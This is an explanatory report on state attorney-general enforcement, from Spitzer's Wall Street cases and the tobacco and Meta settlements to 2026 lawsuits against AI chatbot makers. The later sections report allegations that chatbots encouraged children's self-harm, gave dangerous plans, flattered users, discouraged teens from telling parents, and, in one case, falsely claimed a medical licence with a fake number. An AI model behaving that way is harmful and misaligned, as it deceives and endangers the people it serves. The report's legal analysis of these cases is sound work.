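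It is also unclear how much harm the biased research did. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, found that share prices and trading volumes responded to conflicted analysts' advice as if investors already discounted it, even during the late-1990s bubble. This suggests that the market as a whole was not fooled, though individuals may have been. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* reports a later study of 3,563 "top picks", the stocks that analysts recommended most strongly, from 113 brokerages between 1999 and 2016. The top picks did better than ordinary "buy" ratings, although the companies were more likely to be banking clients. Unlike small investors, professional investors tended to avoid the bad ones.

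The reforms came too late for anyone who had bought internet shares before the bubble burst, and could only protect later investors. The worst emails dated from 2000, Spitzer published them in April 2002, and the court did not enter the ten-firm settlement until October 2003.

### Mutual funds

A mutual fund pools money from many investors and sets one price a day, normally at 4 p.m. in New York. Orders placed after that time are supposed to get the next day's price. In "late trading", which is illegal, a favoured client orders after 4 p.m. and still gets the earlier price, so the client can trade on news that came out after the price was set. In "market timing", a client trades in and out of a fund quickly to exploit prices that have not caught up with events elsewhere, such as a rise in New York after the Tokyo market has closed. The profits from both practices came out of the other investors'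 savings. Market timing is not illegal in itself, but some fund companies allowed it for large clients while telling ordinary investors that they discouraged it.

In September 2003 Spitzer announced a $40 million settlement with Canary Capital Partners, a hedge fund that had used both methods. Canary agreed to cooperate, which gave Spitzer evidence against the fund companies it had dealt with. Several of them settled over the following months, usually with the SEC as well as New York. In December 2003 Alliance Capital agreed to pay $250 million and to cut its management fees by 20% for five years. The SEC joined the agreement on the payment but not the fee cut, because it did not think setting fees was its job. The fee cut is a clear example of a prosecutor making a decision that would normally belong to a regulator or to the market.

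The SEC then wrote rules for the whole industry. Every fund had to appoint a chief compliance officer and disclose its policy on frequent trading. The SEC also proposed requiring orders to reach the fund itself by 4 p.m., but never adopted that rule.

Criminal prosecution was less successful. Theodore Sihpol, a Bank of America broker accused of helping Canary to trade late, went to trial in 2005. The jury acquitted him on 29 counts and could not agree on the other four. His career in the industry was already ruined, so he had less to lose from a trial than his employer did.

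### Marsh and the insurance brokers

A company that needs insurance often pays a broker to find the best policy. Many insurers also paid brokers "contingent commissions", annual bonuses that depended on how much business the broker sent them or how profitable it was. A broker with such a deal may recommend the insurer that pays it most. In October 2004 Spitzer sued Marsh, the largest broker, alleging that it steered clients this way and had sometimes arranged fake bids to make the chosen insurer's price look competitive.

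The shares of Marsh's parent company lost nearly half their value within days. Spitzer said he would not negotiate with its management, and the chief executive, Jeffrey Greenberg, resigned that month. In January 2005 Marsh agreed to pay $850 million to its clients and to stop taking contingent commissions. Aon and Willis, the next largest brokers, accepted similar bans that spring.

The ban lasted five years. The three largest firms argued that it put them at a disadvantage, because smaller brokers had not signed settlements and could still take the commissions. In 2010 New York and other states released the three firms from the ban. New York's insurance regulator replaced it with a rule that brokers must tell clients about their pay. That is a much weaker protection, because clients have to understand the disclosure and act on it. No federal agency could turn the ban into a national rule,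 because the states regulate insurance in the United States.

### The student loan code

Cuomo became AG in January 2007 and soon began investigating the "preferred lender" lists that colleges gave to student borrowers. Students tended to assume the college had picked the cheapest or most reliable lenders. Cuomo's office found some lenders paid colleges a share of the loan revenue, gave gifts and trips to financial aid officers, or supplied staff who answered the college's phones without saying that they worked for the lender.

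Cuomo wrote a code of conduct that banned these practices and asked lenders and colleges to sign it. Citibank and Sallie Mae, two of the biggest lenders, signed in April 2007, and each paid $2 million into a fund to educate students about borrowing. The payments were tiny for firms of that size. New York's legislature put the code into state law within weeks. Congress followed with the Higher Education Opportunity Act of 2008, which requires colleges that deal with lenders to adopt a code banning revenue sharing and most gifts.

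This change was easier to make permanent than the Marsh ban. Congress was already rewriting its main law on higher education, so supporters had a bill to attach it to. The practices were also hard to defend in public, and a lender lost little by giving them up if its competitors had to do the same.

### Did New York withhold criminal charges?

None of these companies signed a deferred prosecution agreement with the AG. Spitzer filed no criminal charges against Merrill or Marsh, but Information Age reports that he threatened Merrill with them before it settled.

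Marsh is the closest case. After Greenberg resigned, Spitzer said he would pursue a civil settlement and not prosecute the company. The change of management worked much like a condition for dropping charges, but no judge supervised the exchange. Because the two sides did not need to write it down as a formal bargain, it is hard for outsiders to judge whether it was fair.

### Why firms settled

Merrill could argue with Spitzer's interpretation of the law, but it could not easily explain to its customers why an analyst had recommended stocks that internal emails called "junk". Publishing the emails also increased the risk of private lawsuits, so a company in Merrill's position had to worry about investors as well as the AG. AI companies also discuss their products in internal messages, and a subpoena for those messages would put similar pressure on them.

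Financial firms are unusually sensitive to accusations. Epstein observes that the loss in an accused firm's market value routinely exceeds any fine it could face. Merrill's loss, which Trone estimated at $4.4 billion, was 44 times its settlement. Brokers depend on their customers' trust, and customers can move their money within days. The firms also had licences to protect. An AI developer that is not publicly traded has no licence to lose and no daily share price, although an accusation may still worry its investors and business customers.

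The small number of firms helped. Ten banks produced much of the research that mattered, nearly all had large offices in New York, and none could leave the state's financial markets to avoid its AG. Once Merrill had signed, the other banks had its published terms as a reference in their own negotiations. Insurance broking was less concentrated, and the firms that stayed outside the settlements eventually made the Marsh ban untenable.

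### Why some changes lasted

The stock research reforms had the most durable support because the SEC and the industry's self-regulatory bodies joined the case and then wrote rules. Congress also wrote rules for student loans. In both cases, the state settlement showed that firms could live with the terms and gave regulators and Congress wording to start from. Nobody wrote a national ban on contingent commissions, and the ban in the settlements ended when New York's officials changed their minds.

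Lucas argues that Spitzer wasted an opportunity by relying on settlements and publicity instead of asking legislators for a permanent law. That is a little unfair, since the Los Angeles Times reported in April 2002 that he was already pushing, without success, for federal legislation on analysts' independence. He could put pressure on firms that had something to lose, but not on Congress, which passed Sarbanes-Oxley only after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

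## How does a state settlement become a national rule?

Congress and federal agencies turned some of New York's settlement terms into rules for every firm. State AGs can also make a company change its conduct across most of the country without federal action, if enough of them settle with it on the same terms. In August 2026, 47 states did this with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over harm to teenagers. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, so in an attempt to extend the terms further, the deal requires Meta to pay the states more if its main competitors accept similar terms.

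### The steps of a multistate action

AGs run a multistate action by agreement, and each still decides for their own state. A large case usually goes through five steps.

1. A few offices lead. Eight led the inquiry into Instagram: California, Florida, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Jersey, Tennessee and Vermont, according to Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, a report for the Associated Press.
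2. The offices investigate together. They usually agree to keep what they learn confidential, so that they can share documents and divide up the reading.
3. If talks fail, they sue. Some states file a joint complaint, often in federal court, while others prefer to sue alone in their own courts under their own law.
4. The lead offices negotiate one text with the company. Other AGs can then sign it, including some who never sued.
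5. The states ask their courts to enter the text as a consent judgment, so one agreement can become dozens of court orders.

Joint investigations help small offices most. A consumer protection division with a handful of lawyers could not investigate a company of Meta's size, but it can join a group that has done so. Alaska Department of Law's *Acting Alaska Attorney General Cori Mills Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement* (2026) reports that the state expects to receive about $16 million, and Mills credits cooperation between offices of both political parties. The company also benefits, because a single negotiation can end its dispute with most states.

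Attorneys general from both parties often join cases against companies. Paul Nolette, a political scientist who has catalogued multistate litigation since the 1980s, distinguishes these cases from suits against the federal government, in which attorneys general now mostly oppose a president of the other party. The Meta group was bipartisan and included nearly every state. The four states that went to trial were California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey.

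### The tobacco settlement

In 1994 Mississippi became the first state to sue the cigarette companies for the cost of treating sick smokers, and most other states followed. In 1997 the companies and a group of AGs agreed on a national deal that needed an act of Congress, but the bill died in the Senate a year later. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately. The other 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest manufacturers in November 1998.

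The manufacturers agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying for as long as they sell cigarettes. They also gave up cartoon characters, billboards and most sponsorship, and closed the industry bodies that had disputed the science on smoking. No legislature had voted for the advertising limits, and Congress might not have been able to impose all of them without violating the companies' right to free speech.

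The signers raised their prices to cover the payments, which gave an opening to small manufacturers that had not signed. Those companies could sell cheaper cigarettes and advertise as before. The agreement tackled this problem in two ways:

- A small manufacturer that joined early could keep roughly its existing share of the market without making payments. It had to pay only if it grew.
- If the signers lost too much of the market to companies outside the agreement, they could cut their payments to the states. A state could avoid its part of the cut by passing and diligently enforcing a law against undercutting. The law made each non-signer put money into escrow for every cigarette it sold, in case the state later sued it.

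All 46 states passed the escrow law, which solved much of the problem. Legislatures had to act because the AGs could not bind companies that had refused to sign. The law also led to years of disputes, in which the signers accused states of lax enforcement and withheld some of the money. Arbitrators later found that several states had not enforced it diligently.

Teenage smoking fell steeply in the years after the settlement, but cigarette taxes were also rising, so the settlement does not explain the whole decline. The AGs had less success in controlling how the money was spent. The agreement did not require states to spend it on preventing smoking, and they have used only a few cents of each dollar for that. Legislatures spent much of the rest on health care and general budgets, and some states sold bonds against future payments to get the cash sooner.

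### From an inquiry to a trial

The Meta case took more than five years. *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) begins its account in May 2021, when 44 AGs urged Facebook, as Meta was then called, to drop a planned version of Instagram for children under 13. That autumn The Wall Street Journal reported that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls, and in November the AGs opened a joint investigation.

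On 24 October 2023, 33 states sued Meta together in federal court in California, and others sued in their own courts. By the time of the trial, 29 states were in the federal case, according to ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication. The states accused Meta of designing its apps to keep children hooked and of misleading the public about the risks, in breach of state UDAP statutes. They also alleged that Meta collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, which the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act forbids.

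Settlement talks went on for more than two years while the lawsuit continued. In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to throw out the states' claims before trial. She also ruled that, if the privacy act applied, Meta had not met the act's requirements for parental notice and consent, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*.

The trial opened on 18 August. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company put profit ahead of safety, and the jury was due to hear from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Meta had said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts told the Associated Press that this was unlikely, if not impossible. The two sides announced their settlement on 26 August, and Meta did not admit wrongdoing.

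Like Merrill Lynch in 2002, Meta faced embarrassing internal evidence and an uncertain penalty. But Merrill settled 43 days after Spitzer went public, while Meta litigated for almost three years. A 13-year-old using Instagram when the AGs opened their investigation was 17 or 18 by the settlement. ChatGPT did not exist when the investigation began, so a similar case against an AI company could easily end after the product in question was gone.

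### The terms of the Meta settlement

The 51 attorneys general who signed represent 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. Meta will pay them between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion over ten years. The maximum comes to $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Texas negotiated its own deal for more than $1 billion.

The main limits apply to users under 18, and some become stricter if Meta's rivals accept similar ones.

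| Term | Now | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram, for five years | One hour, for ten years |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., for ten years |
| Meta's payment | At least $12.2 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

Minnesota's announcement overstates the time limit by calling it a "hard cap". A parent can lift both the time limit and the night block, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Orlando Weekly reports that teenagers can also keep sending direct messages after either one takes effect.

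Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use, mute most notifications during school hours, hide like counts, and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Teenagers will be able to choose a feed that an algorithm has not personalised. Meta must answer 90% of their reports of harmful content within six hours. Within a year, it must be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart with a set level of accuracy. A separate injunction forbids Meta from misleading the public about its safety features.

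These terms are unusually detailed, and an AG can check many of them by opening the app, but they don't change the app's basic design. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, points out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) that Meta can keep infinite scroll, which loads new posts for as long as the user keeps scrolling. The default feed can also stay personalised, since teenagers have to opt for the alternative.

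The states have at least tried to avoid one mistake of the tobacco settlement. California's share, between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion, is earmarked for preventing or treating mental health problems and other harms that social media causes young people. But the legislature and the governor will decide how to spend a significant part of it, and they may interpret the earmark loosely in a bad budget year.

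### Who checks, and for how long

A bipartisan committee of up to six AG offices will agree with Meta on an independent auditor. The auditor can see Meta's raw data, systems and internal documents and interview its staff, though Meta can withhold legally privileged material. Meta must write a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but it can ignore the auditor's other recommendations.

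JURIST reports that the auditor will publish summaries but that the full reports are confidential. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies online platforms, told Bansal and Hendrix that parents would therefore probably not see the data they need to judge the risk to their own child. The 2003 research analyst settlement was better on disclosure because it made banks publish their analysts' ratings.

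Most of Meta's obligations last ten years, but the auditor's term is only five (Illinois Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta*, 2026). The two-hour limit also expires after five years unless rivals accept similar terms. For the remaining five years, the states will have to check Meta's compliance themselves, and the time limit may no longer apply.

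### Claims that survive

The AGs gave up only their own claims, so individuals, schools, school districts and other government bodies can continue thousands of lawsuits over social media and children. The claims the AGs gave up include older ones about Facebook's sharing of user data with outsiders such as Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Most of the settling AGs will divide a further $459 million for those older claims.

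Those plaintiffs will get limited help from the settlement. Only the participating governments and the courts can enforce the agreement, so a parent whose child gets past the night block cannot sue Meta for breaching the settlement. The text also states that it sets no legal standard of care outside the participating states and territories. A family suing in Florida would therefore struggle to argue that the two-hour limit shows what any careful company should do.

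### Paying states to pursue rivals

A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. That is a problem for the states, because the child may spend just as long online, and for Meta, because it loses the user. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) makes the first point and calls on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. AEI, a free-market think tank, notes that matching restrictions would reduce Meta's competitive disadvantage.

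About 30% of the settlement money depends on those rivals becoming bound to "substantively equivalent obligations", including a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and making comparable payments to the states. Meta's appeal named TikTok and YouTube, while several AGs' announcements also list Snapchat. The Associated Press says TikTok and YouTube would have to pay about $5.3 billion between them, but Orlando Weekly says each would have to pay that much.

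The clause gives the AGs a strong financial reason to bind the rivals, although it does not bind them itself. Minnesota would receive $93 million more, and California $600 million more, if the rivals agreed to terms. Joseph McNally, a lawyer quoted in the Daily Journal, calls this a strategic move that encourages AGs to hold TikTok and YouTube to the same standards. The AGs can act on that incentive because they already have cases to pursue. Minnesota and Illinois, for example, have sued TikTok, and a court refused to dismiss Minnesota's suit in March 2026.

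Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls the clause a bounty that a company pays officials to impose rules on its competitors, and has found no precedent for it. The closest comparison is the tobacco agreement, which also made the states' income depend on what happened at other companies. But tobacco states lost money if they failed to stop non-signers from gaining an unfair advantage, and their legislatures had to pass the law to prevent this. Here the states gain money if other companies sign, and the AGs can act without their legislatures.

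The incentive could distort an AG's judgment. If YouTube offered protections that suited a video site better than Meta's terms do, the AG would have a reason to reject them, because protections that differed too much from Meta's might not count as equivalent. Teenagers also lose out if the rivals refuse, because the daily limit on Instagram stays at two hours even if the AGs think one hour is safer.

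The list of rivals is also short. A teenager who has used up the time on all the named apps could move to a game or a companion chatbot whose owner has signed no agreement and has no effect on Meta's payment. The tobacco agreement had no such gap, because the escrow law covered every manufacturer that sold cigarettes in the state.

A clause like this could still be useful against AI developers. A developer may refuse to accept costly safeguards first for fear of losing users to a less careful competitor. An agreement that starts with moderate limits and tightens them when competitors sign reduces that risk.

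### Approval in a day

A federal judge can approve a consent judgment if its terms are fair and it does not violate the law or public policy. The *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) argues that the Meta settlement meets this standard because experienced lawyers negotiated it at arm's length and its terms address the violations the states alleged. Meta and the 29 states in the federal case filed the motion.

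Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement on the day it was filed, although the docket had first allowed responses until 9 September. She pressed the lawyers on the details at a hearing, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, and she knew the case well after years of litigation and a week of trial. But the teenagers whose use of the apps will change, and the rivals whose conduct will affect the payments, had no real chance to comment first. Meta's deadlines began to run on 27 August.

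### TikTok's separate deal

TikTok responded with a different kind of deal. In September 2026, Alabama was due to become the first state to take the company to trial, but the two sides settled that month. TikTok will pay Alabama $116.2 million, almost exactly the amount the state's AG announced it would receive from Meta. It will pay Alabama another $183.8 million if enough other AGs settle with TikTok.

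The agreement copies some of Meta's language, but Keller considers its product commitments weak by comparison. One state's acceptance of weaker terms is unlikely to satisfy the condition in the Meta settlement. Alabama now has a reason to recommend TikTok's terms to other states, even though those states may have to hold out for stricter ones if they want the rest of Meta's money. Companies can evidently use such clauses to lower a standard as well as spread it.

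YouTube does not appear to have accepted equivalent terms. By November 2026, the Meta settlement had influenced the wording of one rival's agreement but had not produced a common rule for the industry.

### The states that stayed out

Florida helped lead the investigation and then refused to sign the settlement. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the payouts "peanuts" compared with the harm to children and promised to take Meta to trial. As of November, Florida was still litigating, so it had received no money or new protections from its case.

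New Mexico has done far better. Earlier in 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay the state $375 million for breaking its consumer protection laws. Minnesota has more than twice as many people, but the most it can receive from the settlement is less than that. Keller notes that New Mexico has since won a $25 billion judgment in a data privacy case linked to Cambridge Analytica. That is more than the total Meta may pay the 47 states. Most of those states settled their own Cambridge Analytica claims for a share of $459 million.

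A judgment of that size may not survive an appeal, as New York found when it lost its award against Donald Trump. If New Mexico collects even a tenth of it, other AGs will have a good reason to refuse the next multistate offer. Multistate settlements depend on most states preferring a guaranteed payment now to the chance of a much larger one later, and a company has less reason to settle with a group if the states with the strongest cases stay out.

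## What have attorneys general done about AI so far?

No attorney general has yet won anything comparable to the Meta settlement from a large AI developer. The clearest concluded cases, against two smaller companies, a hospital software maker and a student lender, brought in a total of $2.5 million. In 2026 the AGs of ten states sued chatbot makers for harming or deceiving users. The accusations in those suits are far more serious, but no court appears to have ruled on whether they are true.

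| Case | What the state objects to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Texas and Pieces Technologies, 2024 | Accuracy claims for a medical tool | Concluded, with no payment and a five-year term |
| Massachusetts and Earnest, 2025 | Decisions on student loans | Concluded, with a $2.5 million payment and about four years of supervision |
| Kentucky against Character Technologies, January 2026 | A companion chatbot's effect on children | Allegations only |
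| Pennsylvania against Character Technologies, May 2026 | A chatbot posing as a psychiatrist | Allegations only, in a case the AG did not bring |
| Florida against OpenAI and Sam Altman, June 2026 | Harm to users, and false claims of safety and reliability | Allegations only |
| Eight states against OpenAI, October 2026 | Harm to children and deception of adults | Allegations only |

### A medical tool in Texas

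Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' conditions and drafts clinical notes. At least four large Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time. Such software sometimes generates false statements, known as hallucinations, which could lead to the wrong treatment if they appear in a patient's notes. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, according to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a note on the case by the law firm Kelley Drye.

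A hospital cannot do much with that number unless it knows which errors count as severe and whether the 100,000 are notes, sentences or words. Ken Paxton, the Texas AG, called the claim "likely inaccurate" and said it might have deceived hospitals, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) dates the court filing to late August 2024. Paxton announced the agreement on 18 September in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024).

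The agreement is an assurance of voluntary compliance, the Texas name for an assurance of discontinuance. Pieces paid nothing. For five years, it has to:

- define any accuracy measure it advertises and explain the calculation, or have an outside auditor substantiate the claim;
- tell customers what types of data and models it used in training, and what the product is for;
- warn customers about known risks to patients and staff, and about kinds of misuse that make errors more likely.

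McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG's Landmark AI Settlement* notes that Pieces may ask to end the agreement early, after one year, for example because it has complied or industry standards have changed.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and said Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement, which the company says never mentions the safety of its products. It told Legal Newsline (*AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*) that it signed the agreement to advance discussions about regulating clinical AI. It also pointed out that no industry-wide system exists for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries.

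The Texas settlement required the company to disclose how it arrived at its advertised accuracy figure, but it did not set a minimum accuracy or establish whether the figure was true. Disclosure is a sensible remedy while there is no standard measure, but it won't help a hospital compare products unless other vendors, which are not bound by the settlement, publish the same details.

### Student loans in Massachusetts

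On 10 July 2025 Andrea Joy Campbell, the Massachusetts AG, announced a settlement with Earnest, which makes and refinances student loans, over how it chose borrowers. Her office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) attributes possible harm to Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants partly to the company's AI models. Earnest denied the allegations, which the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out at length.

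Campbell objected mainly to the "cohort default rate", the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Earnest included it in an applicant's score, so a reliable borrower could lose points because others from the same college had not repaid. Campbell alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than White applicants to lose points this way. Lawyers call it disparate impact when a rule that looks neutral hurts one group more than another.

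She also alleged that:

- until June 2023 Earnest automatically rejected applicants who did not have at least a green card, without considering whether they could repay;
- the company never tested its models for disparate impact;
- employees had to pick the reason for a rejection from a drop-down menu that often lacked the real one, and sometimes had to explain a model's decision without any information on how it had reached it.

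The case shows how an AG can use a federal law through a state one. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending and requires a lender to give specific reasons for a rejection. Campbell treated breaches of that act as violations of the Massachusetts UDAP statute. An AG could not easily do the same in a state whose UDAP statute exempts lenders.

It is weaker evidence that AGs can deal with modern AI, because Campbell's staff had to understand a fairly simple formula. The formula that used the default rate was a scorecard whose variables and weights people had picked. Earnest removed the rate, the most disputed part, in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement. Until 2018 employees could also overrule the model, for instance by offering a better rate to someone with a job at a top law firm. The settlement's definition of an "artificial intelligence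 model" covers any algorithmic tool for automated lending decisions.

Earnest paid the $2.5 million to the state. Campbell may give some of it to consumers but does not have to. The conduct terms will probably matter more, since they amount to a short rulebook for automated lending. Earnest must test its models for discrimination every year and keep an inventory of them that includes their training data, settings and test results. It must use models that people can interpret, so that it can give each rejected applicant an accurate reason. It cannot use the default rate or a school's rank again, or ask applicants for access to their social media accounts.

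Earnest has 180 days to review its own compliance, 90 more to correct any problems and 60 more to report to the AG. It then sends annual reports for three years, for a total of nearly four years of supervision. Most of the other duties have no end date. The AG can ask for raw data on Massachusetts customers, but there is no independent auditor like the one Meta accepted a year later. Earnest may hire an outsider to help with its review.

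### How Kentucky and Florida built their cases

The 2026 lawsuits concern chatbots with millions of users, and some involve deaths. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, filed the first on 8 January against Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. No state had brought a chatbot harm case before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The company runs Character.AI, an app where users talk to AI characters, including some that imitate figures from children's programmes such as *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*.

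In the Kentucky Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), Coleman alleges that the app exposed children to sexual conversations and encouraged suicide and self-injury. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that he cites the suicides of two children, aged 13 and 14. He is seeking a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits from the alleged misconduct. He relies on the UDAP statute and a state data privacy act that took effect eight days before he sued, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke notes in *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot*.

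Florida's AG, James Uthmeier, who refused to sign the Meta settlement, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) has ten counts. Four use the state's UDAP statute and cover unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, as well as the collection of data from children under 13 without parental consent. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, which means harm to the community as a whole. Altman is a defendant in every count except fraudulent misrepresentation.

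Both states make their argument in four steps.

1. The company promised safety. Character Technologies called children's safety a "top priority", and OpenAI advertised that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". If the product was unsafe, the promise was deceptive.
2. The company chose a risky design. Kentucky objects to characters that imitate human friends and to weak age checks. Florida objects to a chatbot that flatters its users, sounds emotional and by default stores personal details for later conversations. It also says the free version does not check anyone's age. An argument about design puts the blame on the company's decisions and not on one particular reply.
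3. The company knew about the risk. Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on LaMDA, a chatbot that Google held back over safety concerns, and Shazeer later talked of launching Character.AI "as fast as we can". OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its model might give advice on committing crimes. Florida also alleges that OpenAI cut the testing of a 2024 model, GPT-4o, from months to a week to launch a day before Google, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time.
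4. The state asks for a penalty for each violation. Kentucky wants $2,000, according to Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026). Florida can ask for up to $10,000 if the violation was wilful, which under its law includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Evidence that the company knew about a danger can therefore make it liable for penalties too.

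As in New York, the total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. Florida says tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13. The maximum would be $200 million if a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 of those children, and $30 billion if it counted one for each of 3 million users of all ages.

### How strong is the evidence?

Florida has not yet shown the kind of evidence Spitzer had against Merrill Lynch. Uthmeier's allegations about OpenAI's internal decisions come largely from news reports, interviews and other people's lawsuits. He claims personal knowledge only of the company's public statements and makes his other allegations on "information and belief". He may obtain internal documents as the case proceeds. Three lawyers from a private firm, Keller Postman, are listed alongside his own staff.

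Much of the research he cites is about AI chatbots in general. For example, researchers at Drexel University found signs of addiction in teenagers' posts about companion chatbots, a different kind of product from ChatGPT. An MIT Media Lab study did find that people who used ChatGPT more over four weeks were lonelier and socialised less, but lonely people may use it more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT more directly by having researchers pose as teenagers. It found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury.

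That test and several of the deaths Uthmeier describes date from 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced its models. The old evidence can still support penalties for past conduct, but it is less useful for an injunction, because OpenAI can argue that its new models behave differently, and the state would have to test those models.

The state's different claims also need different proof. To win on the safety promise, Uthmeier has to meet the usual test for deception, which does not require proof that ChatGPT caused a particular death. For negligence, he has to show that OpenAI's carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm. That will be difficult for the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the Florida case he describes at most length, because the gunman himself decided to kill. Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT told the gunman about his weapon and when the student union was busiest.

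Against the unfairness claim, OpenAI can argue that a very large number of people find ChatGPT useful, and a court would have to decide how to weigh that benefit against a small number of severe injuries.

### A chatbot with a false medical licence

Pennsylvania's case is much narrower. The state's Department of State and medical board, rather than its AG, sued Character Technologies on 1 May 2026 under the law against practising medicine without a licence. The department's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes the investigation, which needed only a free account.

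An investigator searched the app for "psychiatry" and picked a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered him an assessment. When he asked whether Emilie was licensed in Pennsylvania, the chatbot answered yes and gave an invalid licence number. By mid-April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

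The Pennsylvania agencies suing Character.AI ask only for an order to stop. By law, they do not have to show that anyone was hurt, and they do not need the company's internal documents because they can use the conversation as evidence. A court still has to decide whether a company practises medicine when its software plays a doctor. The same advice from a character that did not claim to be a doctor would be harder to challenge. The state also has a complaint form for chatbots that may be practising a profession without a licence, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI Over Fake Medical Claim*.

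An AG could run the same kind of test under a UDAP statute, since falsely claiming to hold a medical licence is clearly deceptive. But the AG would probably ask for more than an order to stop, which would make the case take longer.

### Eight suits in one day

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that all eight used their consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona says the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. In *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI*, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, describes the case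 as being about deception over the chatbot's safety.

The states filed together, but each sued in its own courts. By contrast, most of the states that sued Meta did so jointly in one federal court. Separate suits let each attorney general rely on their own state's statute and ask a local jury for state penalties, and a bad ruling in one case would not defeat the other seven. But arguing eight cases over much the same facts is expensive for a small office as well as for OpenAI. California has since sued the company too, over a security breach by its AI agents.

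OpenAI said that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It gave several facts in its defence:

- ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and users under 18 need a parent's or guardian's permission.
- The version for teenagers has safeguards against material on self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sex.
- Nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity.
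- Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average, and it reminds people to take breaks after long use.

These figures do little to rebut the accusation. The average could be under 15 minutes even if a few teenagers talked to the chatbot for hours, and someone who uses it for homework may also turn to it in distress. Florida says the company does not verify users' ages, so the rule on permission may not stop many children. The figures are more useful for arguing that the benefits outweigh the harm.

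OpenAI also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". This is a fair point because even a complete victory for the eight states would bind only OpenAI. The company can raise legal defences, including free speech and Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post.

None of these suits appears to have led to a ruling on the merits by early December 2026. A defendant in the Kentucky and Pennsylvania suits went bankrupt in October.

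### What the warning letters achieved

Attorneys general warned AI companies before suing them. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to leading developers about chatbots having sexual conversations with children. That December, a bipartisan group of 42 urged more than a dozen technology companies to do more to prevent delusional replies and sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). On 31 March 2026, a group of 42 wrote to Congress to support safety measures for chatbots.

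A letter has no legal force, but it may help in a later case because the company that received it can no longer easily say it did not know about the risk. Kentucky sued Character Technologies a month after the December letter.

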